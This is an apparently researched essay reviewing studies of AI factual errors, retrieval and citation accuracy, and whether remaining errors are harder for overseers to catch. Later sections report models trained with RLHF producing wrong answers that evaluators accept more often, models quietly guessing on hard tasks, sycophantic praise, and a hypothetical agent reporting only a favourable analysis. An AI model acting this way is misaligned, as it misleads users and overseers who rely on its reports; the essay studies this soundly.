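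GPT-4o shows weaker snowballing. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) altered the first sentence of its biographies, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day, and had the model continue. The later sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% without the change. But a wrong birth date implies little about a career, so a more consequential error might have caused more errors later in the biography.

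They also found that, for GPT-4o, the correlation between one claim being false and the next being false was about 0.1. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the equivalent figure is the difference in the table, about 0.21. The actual gap between the models may be smaller, because the GPT-4o analysis more fully removes differences in difficulty between subjects.

Their main explanation for errors in long answers is that the model runs out of facts it knows well and starts inventing details. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. Its 400-word texts were 86.0% accurate when they covered one part of a person's life, such as their career, and 88.3% accurate when they were split between career and early life.

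### Are larger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti writes in the abstract that "Bigger language models are less reliable." The claim rests on degradation, the relative rise in the error rate from the start of an answer to the end. On LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts, degradation was 13.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 152.8% for the largest. But these are percentages of the starting error rate, which was 63.0% for the smallest model and only 11.1% for the largest. The error rate at the end was therefore about 72% for the smallest (63.0% × 1.139) and 28% for the largest (11.1% × 2.528).

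The same calculation for other sizes, and for WildHallucinations, which covers subjects from real chatbot conversations, gives these approximate error rates:

| Qwen3 model | LongFact++, start | LongFact++, end | WildHallucinations, start | WildHallucinations, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 72% | 89% | 92% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% | 59% | 82% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 42% | 50% | 87% |
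| 14 billion | 19% | 34% | 54% | 70% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 28% | 45% | 85% |

On LongFact++, larger models make fewer errors at both the start and end of answers, so the headline is wrong as most readers would understand it. Results on WildHallucinations support it more. There, the error rate at the start halves with larger models, but the rate at the end falls only from 92% to 85%. The exact figures are uncertain because the test covered only 48 subjects of middling difficulty and the 14-billion model did better than the 32-billion one. They still suggest that size does little to reduce errors in the later parts of answers on harder subjects.

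The opening of an answer does become a worse guide to the rest. In the largest model's LongFact++ answers, about 11% of the first few claims are false, compared with 28% by the end, so someone who checks only the early claims may underestimate the errors that follow. An overseer with time for only a few checks should include some late claims. Chakrabarti didn't test the much larger commercial models, so it is unknown whether the gap is as wide in them.

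### Follow-on errors are harder to flag

Farquhar and colleagues detected arbitrary answers by measuring semantic entropy, which is how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. A high score suggests that the model is guessing. Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy for false claims from four Qwen3 models, using 25 samples per prompt. The average score was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim. There were 10,900 of these follow-on errors and 2,858 first errors.

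This is a way for errors to become less detectable within a single answer. But a score that is 30% lower doesn't mean that the detector misses 30% more errors. The number it misses depends on the threshold and on how true claims score. The low scores may also come partly from how Chakrabarti adapted the method to single claims. The detector checks whether each of the other samples supports, contradicts or doesn't address the claim. If a model invents a prize and then names the presenter, most other samples will mention neither. The detector counts those samples as agreeing with each other, so the score is low. A detector that checked the claim against outside evidence wouldn't have this problem.

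### Errors in a 200-claim report

Even a low error rate produces false claims in a long report. If 1% of claims are false, a report with 200 claims contains two errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

**1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%**

For a 95% chance of no errors at all, the model could make only about one error in 3,900 claims.

When errors cluster, fewer reports contain any, but the average number of errors per report stays the same. If half of all false claims lead directly to another, as in the 8-billion model's mixed answers, the chance that a report contains at least one error falls to about 64%, and the reports with errors contain about three on average. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) found a related pattern in Google's and OpenAI's research agents, which search and write over many steps. More than 57% of the errors that later errors appeared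 to build on came early in the run, so checking the early premises could prevent several errors at once.

An error rate of 1% is also optimistic for many uses. OpenAI measured a rate of 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking's claims in ChatGPT, and a 200-claim report would contain nine errors at that rate.

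## Which errors does retrieval remove, and which does it leave?

Retrieval removes many errors about rare facts, because a model needs only one reliable page to answer from. It also removes most invented references. But it leaves many claims whose cited source is real but doesn't support them, and a checker can catch those only by reading the source. Retrieval also adds some errors, such as answers taken from outdated pages.

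### How a search can go wrong

A model with web search decides whether to search, writes a query, gets a ranked list of results, reads some of them and writes an answer with citations. Each step can introduce an error.

If the model doesn't search, it answers from memory. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites a test in which four models ran a search on 88% to 94% of the questions that needed one, so the worst of them skipped the search on about one in eight.

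A search query can repeat a mistake in the user's question. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about BBC stories from the same day. Models that got 88% to 96% right on well-formed questions got only 19% to 70% right when the researchers added a false detail to the question, as a user who misremembered the story might. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

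The search engine may also rank a similar but wrong page above the right one. One Hindi question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the model answered from English-language shipping reports, which gave 10% to 12%. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

After searching, the model has to read what it found, but models often answer from the short extracts in the search results, called snippets, without opening a page. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over in March, but the model searched once, opened none of the 18 results and replied that Chriss was the CEO, with a link to the company's website.

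In the last step, the model may ignore the evidence or attach it to the wrong sentence. The risk is greater in deep-research agents because the component that writes the report may never see the web pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a writing agent that works from one-page notes by other agents, a plan that usually has no citations, and a list of web addresses whose titles it may also use as evidence. If a note misstates a page, the report can repeat the mistake with a genuine link beside it.

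When chatbots answer short questions about the news, their main difficulty is finding the right page. Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the chatbots' 1,497 errors by cause. The chatbot had found too little relevant material in 39% of the errors, had found a related source with different details in 33%, and had misread the right source in only 3%. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so these shares are approximate.

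### Rare facts and unwritten ones

A model usually has to see a fact many times in training to recall it, but with search it needs to find only one page that states it. In a test by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking got 95.1% with web search. Because SimpleQA's answer key contains errors, there is little room left to improve on that score.

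Search helps with recent events for the same reason. On the BBC questions, models got 89% to 97% right with search and 51% to 61% without it; random guessing would have scored 20%. These questions were multiple choice, and when Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%.

Retrieval therefore works against the shift of errors toward facts that are rare in training text. The remaining errors should mostly involve facts that search engines find poorly. In the BBC test, failed searches were most common for local details, such as incidents in a single village or remarks by people whom the English-language media don't cover. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a deliberately difficult browsing test, put 423 questions to five models with built-in search, and all five failed to correctly answer the same 244. A reader checking a wrong answer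 to one of those questions would probably struggle to find the evidence too.

Retrieval can't supply answers that nobody has published, such as most people's birthdays or a definitive account of why a particular company declined. Search will still return pages about the person or the company, and these can make a wrong answer more likely. *Sufficient Context*, by Hailey Joren and colleagues, first released in 2024, found that models given documents without enough information to answer the question often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Google's Gemma was wrong on about 10% of questions when given no documents and on 66% when given documents like these.

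Questions for which a search finds no good document may be harder, which could explain part of that rise. But Fan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models answering from memory, which declined questions about made-up artworks and papers more often than questions about obscure real ones. Models seem more likely to guess when they have a little information about a subject, whether from memory or from a document, than when they have none. One remedy is for the system to check whether the documents are sufficient before it answers, and to abstain or search again if they aren't.

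### Short answers with search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), from Google, includes a test of how well models use search. Every model used the same search engine, so differences in the results come from the models. Most of the 1,884 questions require several facts. For one, the model must add the birth years of three Olympic boxers. The researchers removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

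The wrong answers in this table are what remains after subtracting the right and declined ones from 100%.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| o3 | 74.8% | 7.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 3.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% |

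Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting declined questions as errors. Counting only wrong answers, the error rate halved. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved less. In March 2026 Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported that it led the test with 86% right.

Models with search still differ in how readily they guess. Per 100 questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave 14 fewer right answers than Gemini 3 Pro, but also about four fewer wrong ones. Claude's results are better only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

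The test can't reveal much about outdated sources, because the researchers kept only questions whose answers were unlikely to change within five years. It also doesn't check whether the source a model cites supports its answer.

### Detailed answers with citations

HalluHard checks the sources that models cite. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions in law, medicine, academic research and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model being tested has to cite a source for every factual claim. In the first three fields, an automated judge takes up to five claims from each reply, looks for the cited source, and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails if its reference is wrong or the source doesn't support it. In programming, a whole reply fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

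These are the failure rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

Search cut the failures by a third to two thirds in research and medicine, but it helped less consistently elsewhere. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did no better in law, and Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in programming.

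For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported how often the reference was wrong and how often the source failed to support the claim. Subtracting the wrong references from all failed claims leaves those with a sound reference but unsupported content. Per 100 claims, the results are roughly:

| Model | Wrong reference | Sound reference, unsupported content | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
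| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28 | 47 | 75 |
| with search | 6 | 46 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 45 | 84 |
| with search | 7 | 23 | 30 |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models, but for GPT-5.2-thinking it barely changed the number of claims that cite a real paper for something it doesn't contain. Those claims are harder to check because someone has to read the paper, while anyone can discover an invented reference by searching for its title.

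An overseer who checks only that each reference exists and its details are correct would miss 47 bad claims per 100 from GPT-5.2-thinking without search and 46 with it, even though the total number of bad claims fell by almost a third. For Claude Opus 4.5, the number missed would fall from 45 to 23. The share of bad claims missed would rise for both models, from 63% to 88% for GPT and from 54% to 76% for Claude. With search, both models made fewer errors, but a larger share of them were in claims that are harder to check. This shift would matter much less to an overseer who reads every source closely.

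The remaining failure rates may look worse than they are. A claim can be true even if the cited paper doesn't support it. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about content, so some failures are probably the judge's mistakes. The questions are also deliberately hard, and OpenAI's own figure for gpt-5-thinking's claims in ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing was far lower, at 4.5%.

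Some of the failures have a practical cause that developers can fix. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open from a link. GPT cited papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedias. Without search, the average failure rate fell from 72% for GPT-5 to 59% for the newer GPT-5.2, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much more capable models since.

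### Legal research tools

The legal questions in HalluHard come mostly from an earlier Stanford study. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve cases and statutes from the companies' own databases. Some legal technology companies had advertised such tools as free of hallucinations. The study, *Hallucination-Free?*, found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited an authority that didn't support it.

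In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues reused 200 of the Stanford questions to test two general-purpose models with open web search. About a third of each model's legal claims failed. We can't compare that directly with the Stanford result, because the Stanford team counted whole answers rather than single claims, and the models had different material to search. But it shows that legal questions remained difficult for much more capable models. One likely reason is that a real case on the right subject may still not support the argument, and a search engine can't determine that by matching words.

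### Audits of reports and news answers

Links in deep-research reports aren't always real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of web addresses were invented. It also cites earlier tests of whether linked pages support the claims, with scores from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a report with 200 citations, those scores would mean 12 to 44 unsupported claims. The true numbers could be higher, because such tests assume every link leads to a real page.

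News organizations have found sourcing problems more often than factual ones in AI assistants' answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organized a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. Of these, 45% had at least one significant problem, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. The EBU and the BBC found improvements since an earlier BBC study, but caution that results from many publishers aren't directly comparable with those from the BBC alone.

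Gemini did worst in this test, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. Four months later, Gemini 3 Flash did best in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, with 96% right. The newer model was probably better, but the tests also measured different things. The journalists judged whole answers and their attributions, while Suzgun and colleagues counted only whether the chatbot picked the right option, so a correct answer attributed to the wrong source could count as a problem in the first test but not in the second.

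### The errors that remain, and how to catch them

Even when a link opens and leads to a real source, five kinds of error can remain. They require different checks, and the last can take far more work than the others.

| Error | Example | What a checker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Misread source | A model writes that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive facts, when its designers required answers that don't change | Find the relevant passage and understand it |
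| Correct source for the wrong claim | A figure for crude oil imports appears as the figure for all imports | Compare the subject, period and scope of the source with those of the claim |
| Unreliable source | The cited page contains the claim, but the page is wrong | Judge who published it and find independent evidence |
| Outdated source | An old page on PayPal's website supports the claim that Alex Chriss runs the company | Look for a later source, even if the cited one agrees |
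| Unsupported synthesis | Each trial in a review is described correctly, but together they don't justify the conclusion | Read all the sources in full, with enough expertise to notice what is missing |

Catching a misread source can take seconds if it's a news story and much longer if it's a technical paper. To test HalluHard's judge, two postgraduate students checked just over 120 claims from ten replies about research. It took them around ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. At that pace, checking a 200-claim report would take a working day or two.

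Tests that check only whether a source supports a claim don't catch errors that come from unreliable sources. A model passes if it accurately repeats a false statement from a bad website. The PayPal answer would also pass, and a user who followed the link would come away more confident in it.

Walters and colleagues tested models on 225 facts that had changed after training, such as which club a footballer plays for. In one set of questions that asked for a source, 33 outdated answers cited one for the claim. In 27 of those, the cited page contradicted the answer, so a reader could have caught the mistake by reading the page.

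Retrieval leaves some errors because models often don't open the pages they find. When seven model configurations received identical search results, their answers were outdated 6.4% of the time if they opened no page and 1.3% of the time if they opened a page and cited it. Some of this gap could reflect differences between models, since the weakest one also opened pages least often. But reading does help, since Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

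Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, still accepted 8 of 49 when given the page, down from 16 without it. Walters and colleagues estimated which answer the model favored at each layer of its computation. In the failed cases, the current club was ahead at first, but the outdated one overtook it in the final layers. The model had used the new evidence, but not enough to override the old answer. The researchers didn't intervene in the computation, so their results describe the failure but don't prove its cause.

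Unsupported synthesis is the hardest of these errors to measure. HalluHard checks claims one at a time, so a report could pass on every claim and still reach a conclusion that its sources don't justify. FACTS and AA-Omniscience contain only questions with short answers, so they don't test such conclusions either.

### Does a link make a claim easier to check?

When an answer links to its sources, readers who open the links can usually catch an invented source, a wrong number or a misattributed quotation quickly, because they know where to start looking.

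For readers who don't open links, retrieval makes claims more likely to be true but removes one of the best warning signs, a reference that doesn't exist. The presence of a link is a poor sign of accuracy. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers to the BBC questions and got 85% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 85% and got 94% right. Across all six chatbots, Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between citation and accuracy, although six chatbots are too few to rule one out.

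They also argue that readers are inclined to trust a system that fails 5% of the time, but not a less accurate one. That is plausible, but their study tested chatbots, not readers, so how much a link makes readers less careful is still uncertain.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link each important claim to the specific evidence for it, show where sources contradict each other, and make claims easy to check. Readers would catch a misread source much faster with a link to the exact paragraph than with a link to a 40-page PDF. The more precise link would do little about an unreliable source, and it could even hide an unsupported synthesis, because the evidence against a conclusion is often in a paragraph that the model didn't cite.

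## Are the remaining errors the ones that are hardest to check?

A growing share of the remaining errors are probably hard to check, but the evidence is indirect. Errors that anyone could notice seem to have fallen faster than errors that take time or expertise to find. Whether people accept more falsehoods depends largely on how much difficult work they give the models.

### Why errors might shift

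Four mechanisms could concentrate errors in claims that are hard to check. One is that few sources mention a rare fact, so a model has trouble recalling it and an overseer has little to check it against. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) split 100 references at the median citation count of 818. The more cited half had an average accuracy score of 1.25, and the less cited half had 0.73.

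AI checkers also struggle with little-known papers. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models verify citations, found that most models raised far more false alarms on papers from 2024 and 2025 than on papers from 2021 to 2023. Mistral Large rejected 25% of the genuine older references and 79% of the genuine newer ones. It also caught more of the fakes among the newer references (95%, up from 72%), but only because it rejected most references, real or fake. The models had presumably seen few of the newer papers in training. A checker that looked up each paper in an index wouldn't have this problem, so rarity matters most when overseers rely on what they already know or when no index covers the fact.

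Training can also shift errors toward claims that are harder to check, because developers correct the mistakes that they or their graders notice. A grader with a few minutes per answer will mark down a wrong capital city but may miss a misread clinical trial. Training on those grades makes wrong capitals rarer but does little about misread trials, and it may even reward a misreading that sounds convincing.

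Automated checks have a similar limit. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, examined 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. These tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Some of the remaining errors are small mistakes in bibliographic details, which the tools copy from their source index. In the others, a tool cites a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, which such code can't detect.

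Users filter errors as well. A programmer deletes code that crashes, and an editor cuts a date she knows is wrong. Errors that nobody noticed therefore make up a larger share of the errors in the text they keep, even if the model never changes.

Finally, people give better models harder work. Someone who trusted a chatbot in 2023 only to tidy up emails may now ask one to review a scientific literature. *AI in Science*, by Rodchenko, Pollard and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The growing backlog suggests that for many scientists AI speeds up producing ideas more than testing them, though an untested hypothesis isn't an error. A single survey also can't show whether the tasks have become harder over time.

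### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 900 easy to check and 100 hard. It gets 10% of the easy claims and 30% of the hard ones wrong. The overseer catches 90% of the errors in the easy claims but only 20% of those in the hard ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the mechanisms combine.

The model makes 90 errors on easy claims, and the overseer misses 9 of them. It makes 30 errors on hard claims, and the overseer misses 24. A better model gets 1% of easy claims and 15% of hard claims wrong. In the last row of this table, people respond to the improvement by giving the model harder work, so 400 of the 1,000 claims are hard.

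| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors | Hard share of errors | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90 | 30 | 120 | 25% | 33 |
| Better model, same work | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% | 13 |
| Better model, harder work | 6 | 60 | 66 | 91% | 49 |

If the work stays the same, the share of errors that are hard to check more than doubles, but the overseer misses 13 errors instead of 33. If the work gets harder to check, the new model makes only about half as many errors as the old one, but the overseer misses more errors than with the old one. The benefit disappears once about 270 of the 1,000 claims are hard to check. It would also disappear if the mix stayed the same and people asked for 2.6 times as many claims.

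Better checking could bring the number of undetected errors back down to 33. With 400 hard claims, the overseer would have to catch 46% of the hard errors, up from 20%.

The balance between hard and easy errors among those that get through is a product of three ratios:

**undetected hard errors ÷ undetected easy errors = (hard claims ÷ easy claims) × (hard error rate ÷ easy error rate) × (share of hard errors missed ÷ share of easy errors missed)**

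For the older model, this is 1/9 × 3 × 8, or about 2.7. For the better model, it is 1/9 × 15 × 8, or about 13, on the same work and 2/3 × 15 × 8, or 80, on harder work. Harder work changes the first ratio, rarity and selective training change the second, and the third comes from filtering by users.

The share of errors that are hard to check therefore rises only if the error rate on easy-to-check claims falls by a larger factor than the rate on hard-to-check ones. In this example, the easy rate fell tenfold and the hard rate only twofold. If both had halved, the hard share would have stayed at 25%.

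### Fifty findings, retested

Queen and Zou (2026) provide the broadest evidence on which errors have faded. Their Stanford study, *The shelf life of LLM findings*, used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to repeat the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect was left at the end of September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger.

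The finding that models often invent citations is among those that no longer hold. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they rarely got invented references, though some models still produced them. Recent models have also mostly stopped miscounting letters, making arithmetic errors in unusual number bases and failing to find a fact in the middle of a long text.

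Errors in niche domains and failures on questions that require combining two facts have weakened but not disappeared. Two of the three findings that strengthened are about judgment. Models acting as judges prefer their own output, and models' praise follows the user's preferences. An overseer can count letters or search for a title in seconds, but needs a specialist to catch a niche error and may have no way to prove that praise is undeserved. On the whole, the pattern fits a shift toward errors that are harder to check.

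Invented software packages don't fit the idea that the remaining errors are the hardest to check. Models still invent packages, though less often than before. These errors are easy to check, since trying to install a package that doesn't exist produces an error message, unless an attacker has registered the name. Most packages are obscure, so a package's rarity may matter more here than how easy it is to check.

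The categories are also coarse, so a finding with 19% of its effect left counts as expired and one with 21% counts as weakened. The 50 findings aren't a random sample of errors either. Failures become famous partly because they are easy to demonstrate, and developers have a strong incentive to fix a failure once people start joking about it. We therefore can't learn much from the retest about errors that were always hard to see.

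Models still invent citations on harder questions. In the HalluHard test, GPT-5.2-thinking without web search gave a wrong reference for 28 of every 100 claims about research. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the Stanford results as showing that the best models invent no citations or almost none. The results differ partly because HalluHard's questions cover narrower subjects and the test counts a real paper with wrong details as a wrong reference. GPT-5.2 is also older than the best models in the Stanford study.

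A problem with much of the published evidence is that it comes from old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the publication testing it appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 paper that tested only GPT-4o but reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions.

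Queen and Zou estimate that most findings expire or weaken substantially within 15 months of publication, so some are out of date almost as soon as they appear. If obvious errors fade fastest, readers of such studies will overestimate the frequency of those errors most and may underestimate the share of remaining errors that are subtle.

### From invented references to flawed ones

The references that Smith and colleagues collected show the mix of errors more directly. Their checking service sorted each reference as fully verified, unverified or somewhere in between. The intermediate group contains real papers with wrong details, such as the year or a co-author, and doubtful cases that a person has to decide. Smith and colleagues give the verified and unverified shares for three sizes of Llama, and the other columns are calculated from those.

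| Llama model | Fully verified | Intermediate | Unverified | Intermediate as a share of imperfect references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 30% | 28% | 42% | 40% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% | 54% |

From the smallest model to the largest, unverified references fell by about two thirds and intermediate ones by about half, so the intermediate group grew from 40% to 54% of the imperfect references. An overseer who only searched for each title would reject most of the unverified references but could accept all the intermediate ones. Even so, this overseer would be better off with the largest model, accepting at most 15 intermediate references per 100 instead of 28.

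This calculation uses data from only one model family, and each model produced at most 240 references. With so few references, a rise this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if the true shares were equal. The intermediate group is also a mixture. Human reviewers looked at 66 of the doubtful cases and judged that 52 were not real papers. A wrong year is also only slightly harder to catch than a fake title, since anyone who finds the paper can compare the details.

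The study also has data on a subtler problem, which is whether a real paper is relevant to the topic. Since the quality score is authenticity multiplied by relevance, dividing a model's average quality by its average authenticity gives a rough average relevance for the authentic references:

| Model | Authenticity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
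| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Claude Opus 4.6's shortfall in authenticity was less than a seventh of Llama 3.1 8B's, while its shortfall in relevance was about half. This looks like a shift toward errors that are harder to check, because judging relevance takes some knowledge of the field. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's shortfalls were both about a fifth of Llama's, so relevance doesn't have to improve more slowly than authenticity. The relevance scores are also approximate, because another model, Kimi K2, assigned them, and human raters often disagreed with it about whether a paper was fully or only partly relevant.

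### Earlier warnings about convincing errors

The worry that better models make less visible errors became prominent in 2024, when Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared several model families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Early models often avoided questions. Larger models with more training to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers much more often, including on hard questions where human supervisors frequently missed the errors. Users also couldn't rely on the larger models to be right on any range of easy questions.

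In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues gathered dozens of examples of similar failures in models they hadn't covered, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples were anecdotal, and results from later models have been mixed. GPT-5-mini declines far more questions than o4-mini did, and Gemini 4 Argon declines far more than Gemini 3 Flash. In the Stanford retest, several of the easy failures had also mostly disappeared. The paper still describes the models of its time well, but later models didn't have to follow the same pattern.

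The same year, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined a possible cause, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This form of post-training rewards a model for answers that human raters like, usually through a "reward model" that imitates the raters. The paper tested whether RLHF teaches models to give answers that look right but aren't.

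They used two small models with seven billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators then judged the output from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes per answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on test cases of their own. The models got hardly any better at the tasks, but the evaluators accepted many more wrong outputs:

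| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model built on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' wrong answers were harder to spot. Before RLHF, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more plausible. The programming model wrote denser code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The program written before RLHF passed 58%, but its error was easy to find.

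A later reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), undermined much of this. It found that the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

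When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to the newer Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They reran only one of the two story experiments and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They still consider the underlying risk plausible but think the reported effects are much too large.

The repaired experiment suggests that ordinary RLHF needn't make errors more convincing if the grader has what it needs to tell right from wrong. The grader often lacks this for claims that are hard to check, so the flawed experiment may resemble training on such claims more closely than the repaired one does. But the effect seems fragile, because when Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts while keeping Llama 3.1 and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose.

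### Research results and proofs

Research results and proofs are difficult to check because a reader sees only the finished argument and has to reconstruct the work behind it. An AI agent could analyze a dataset in twenty ways and report only the one that gave a striking result. Every number in its report might be correct, but the conclusion would still be overstated. A proof could have forty sound steps and one that doesn't follow, even if the theorem is true. Checking individual claims against sources wouldn't catch either problem.

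The evidence on how models behave in such work is more indirect than the evidence on references. Petty et al. (2026) studied tasks with many interdependent steps. They give the everyday example of using a credit card statement to find out whether you spent more in one year than in another. As the tasks in the study became harder, models began to guess instead of working out a method and following it. They call this "quiet quitting" when nobody reads the model's working.

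A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so an overseer who spot-checks a few final answers could easily conclude that the model is solving the problems. The overseer would have to read the model's working to detect the guessing, and that takes longest on the tasks where models are most likely to guess. Something similar could happen in research if a model asserted a difficult step instead of deriving it.

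Errors on harder tasks aren't always harder to detect, because guesses tend to vary between attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part, which recurs across attempts, and an incoherent part, which changes. The incoherent part made up a growing share of the errors as tasks got harder and reasoning got longer. Asking again and comparing the answers, which caught many wrong answers to SimpleQA questions, can therefore expose incoherent errors on harder tasks too, although repeating a long research task takes a lot of compute.

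Comparing answers from different models may be a less effective way to catch errors. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated in questions about Bayesian probability and areas where the science is changing. On the hardest questions, models from different families made identical errors, so a user who asked several of them would have been reassured by their agreement.

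Some of that agreement could have less worrying explanations. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and one is often more plausible than the rest. Where the science is changing, the answer key may also be out of date. The study can't establish whether the models shared training data or learned the same mistaken associations for other reasons.

If a model writes a proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program can check every step. A person then only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original theorem, which can be tricky but is usually much less work than checking the proof. This can let almost anyone trust a result that only a few specialists could otherwise verify. No comparable program can check whether an empirical paper has overstated its results, so as proof checking improves, overstated findings could make up a larger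 share of the errors that get through.

### Why the shift may do little harm

Training on claims that graders can check may also make a model more accurate on claims they can't. A model that learns pharmacology well enough to answer exam questions can use the same knowledge to interpret a clinical trial. Rewarding answers that sound right can also improve accuracy, because giving the correct answer is often the easiest way to sound right. In the repaired story experiment, the reward model had learned only which chatbot answers people prefer, but training with it still raised accuracy by 23 points once the model being trained could read the story.

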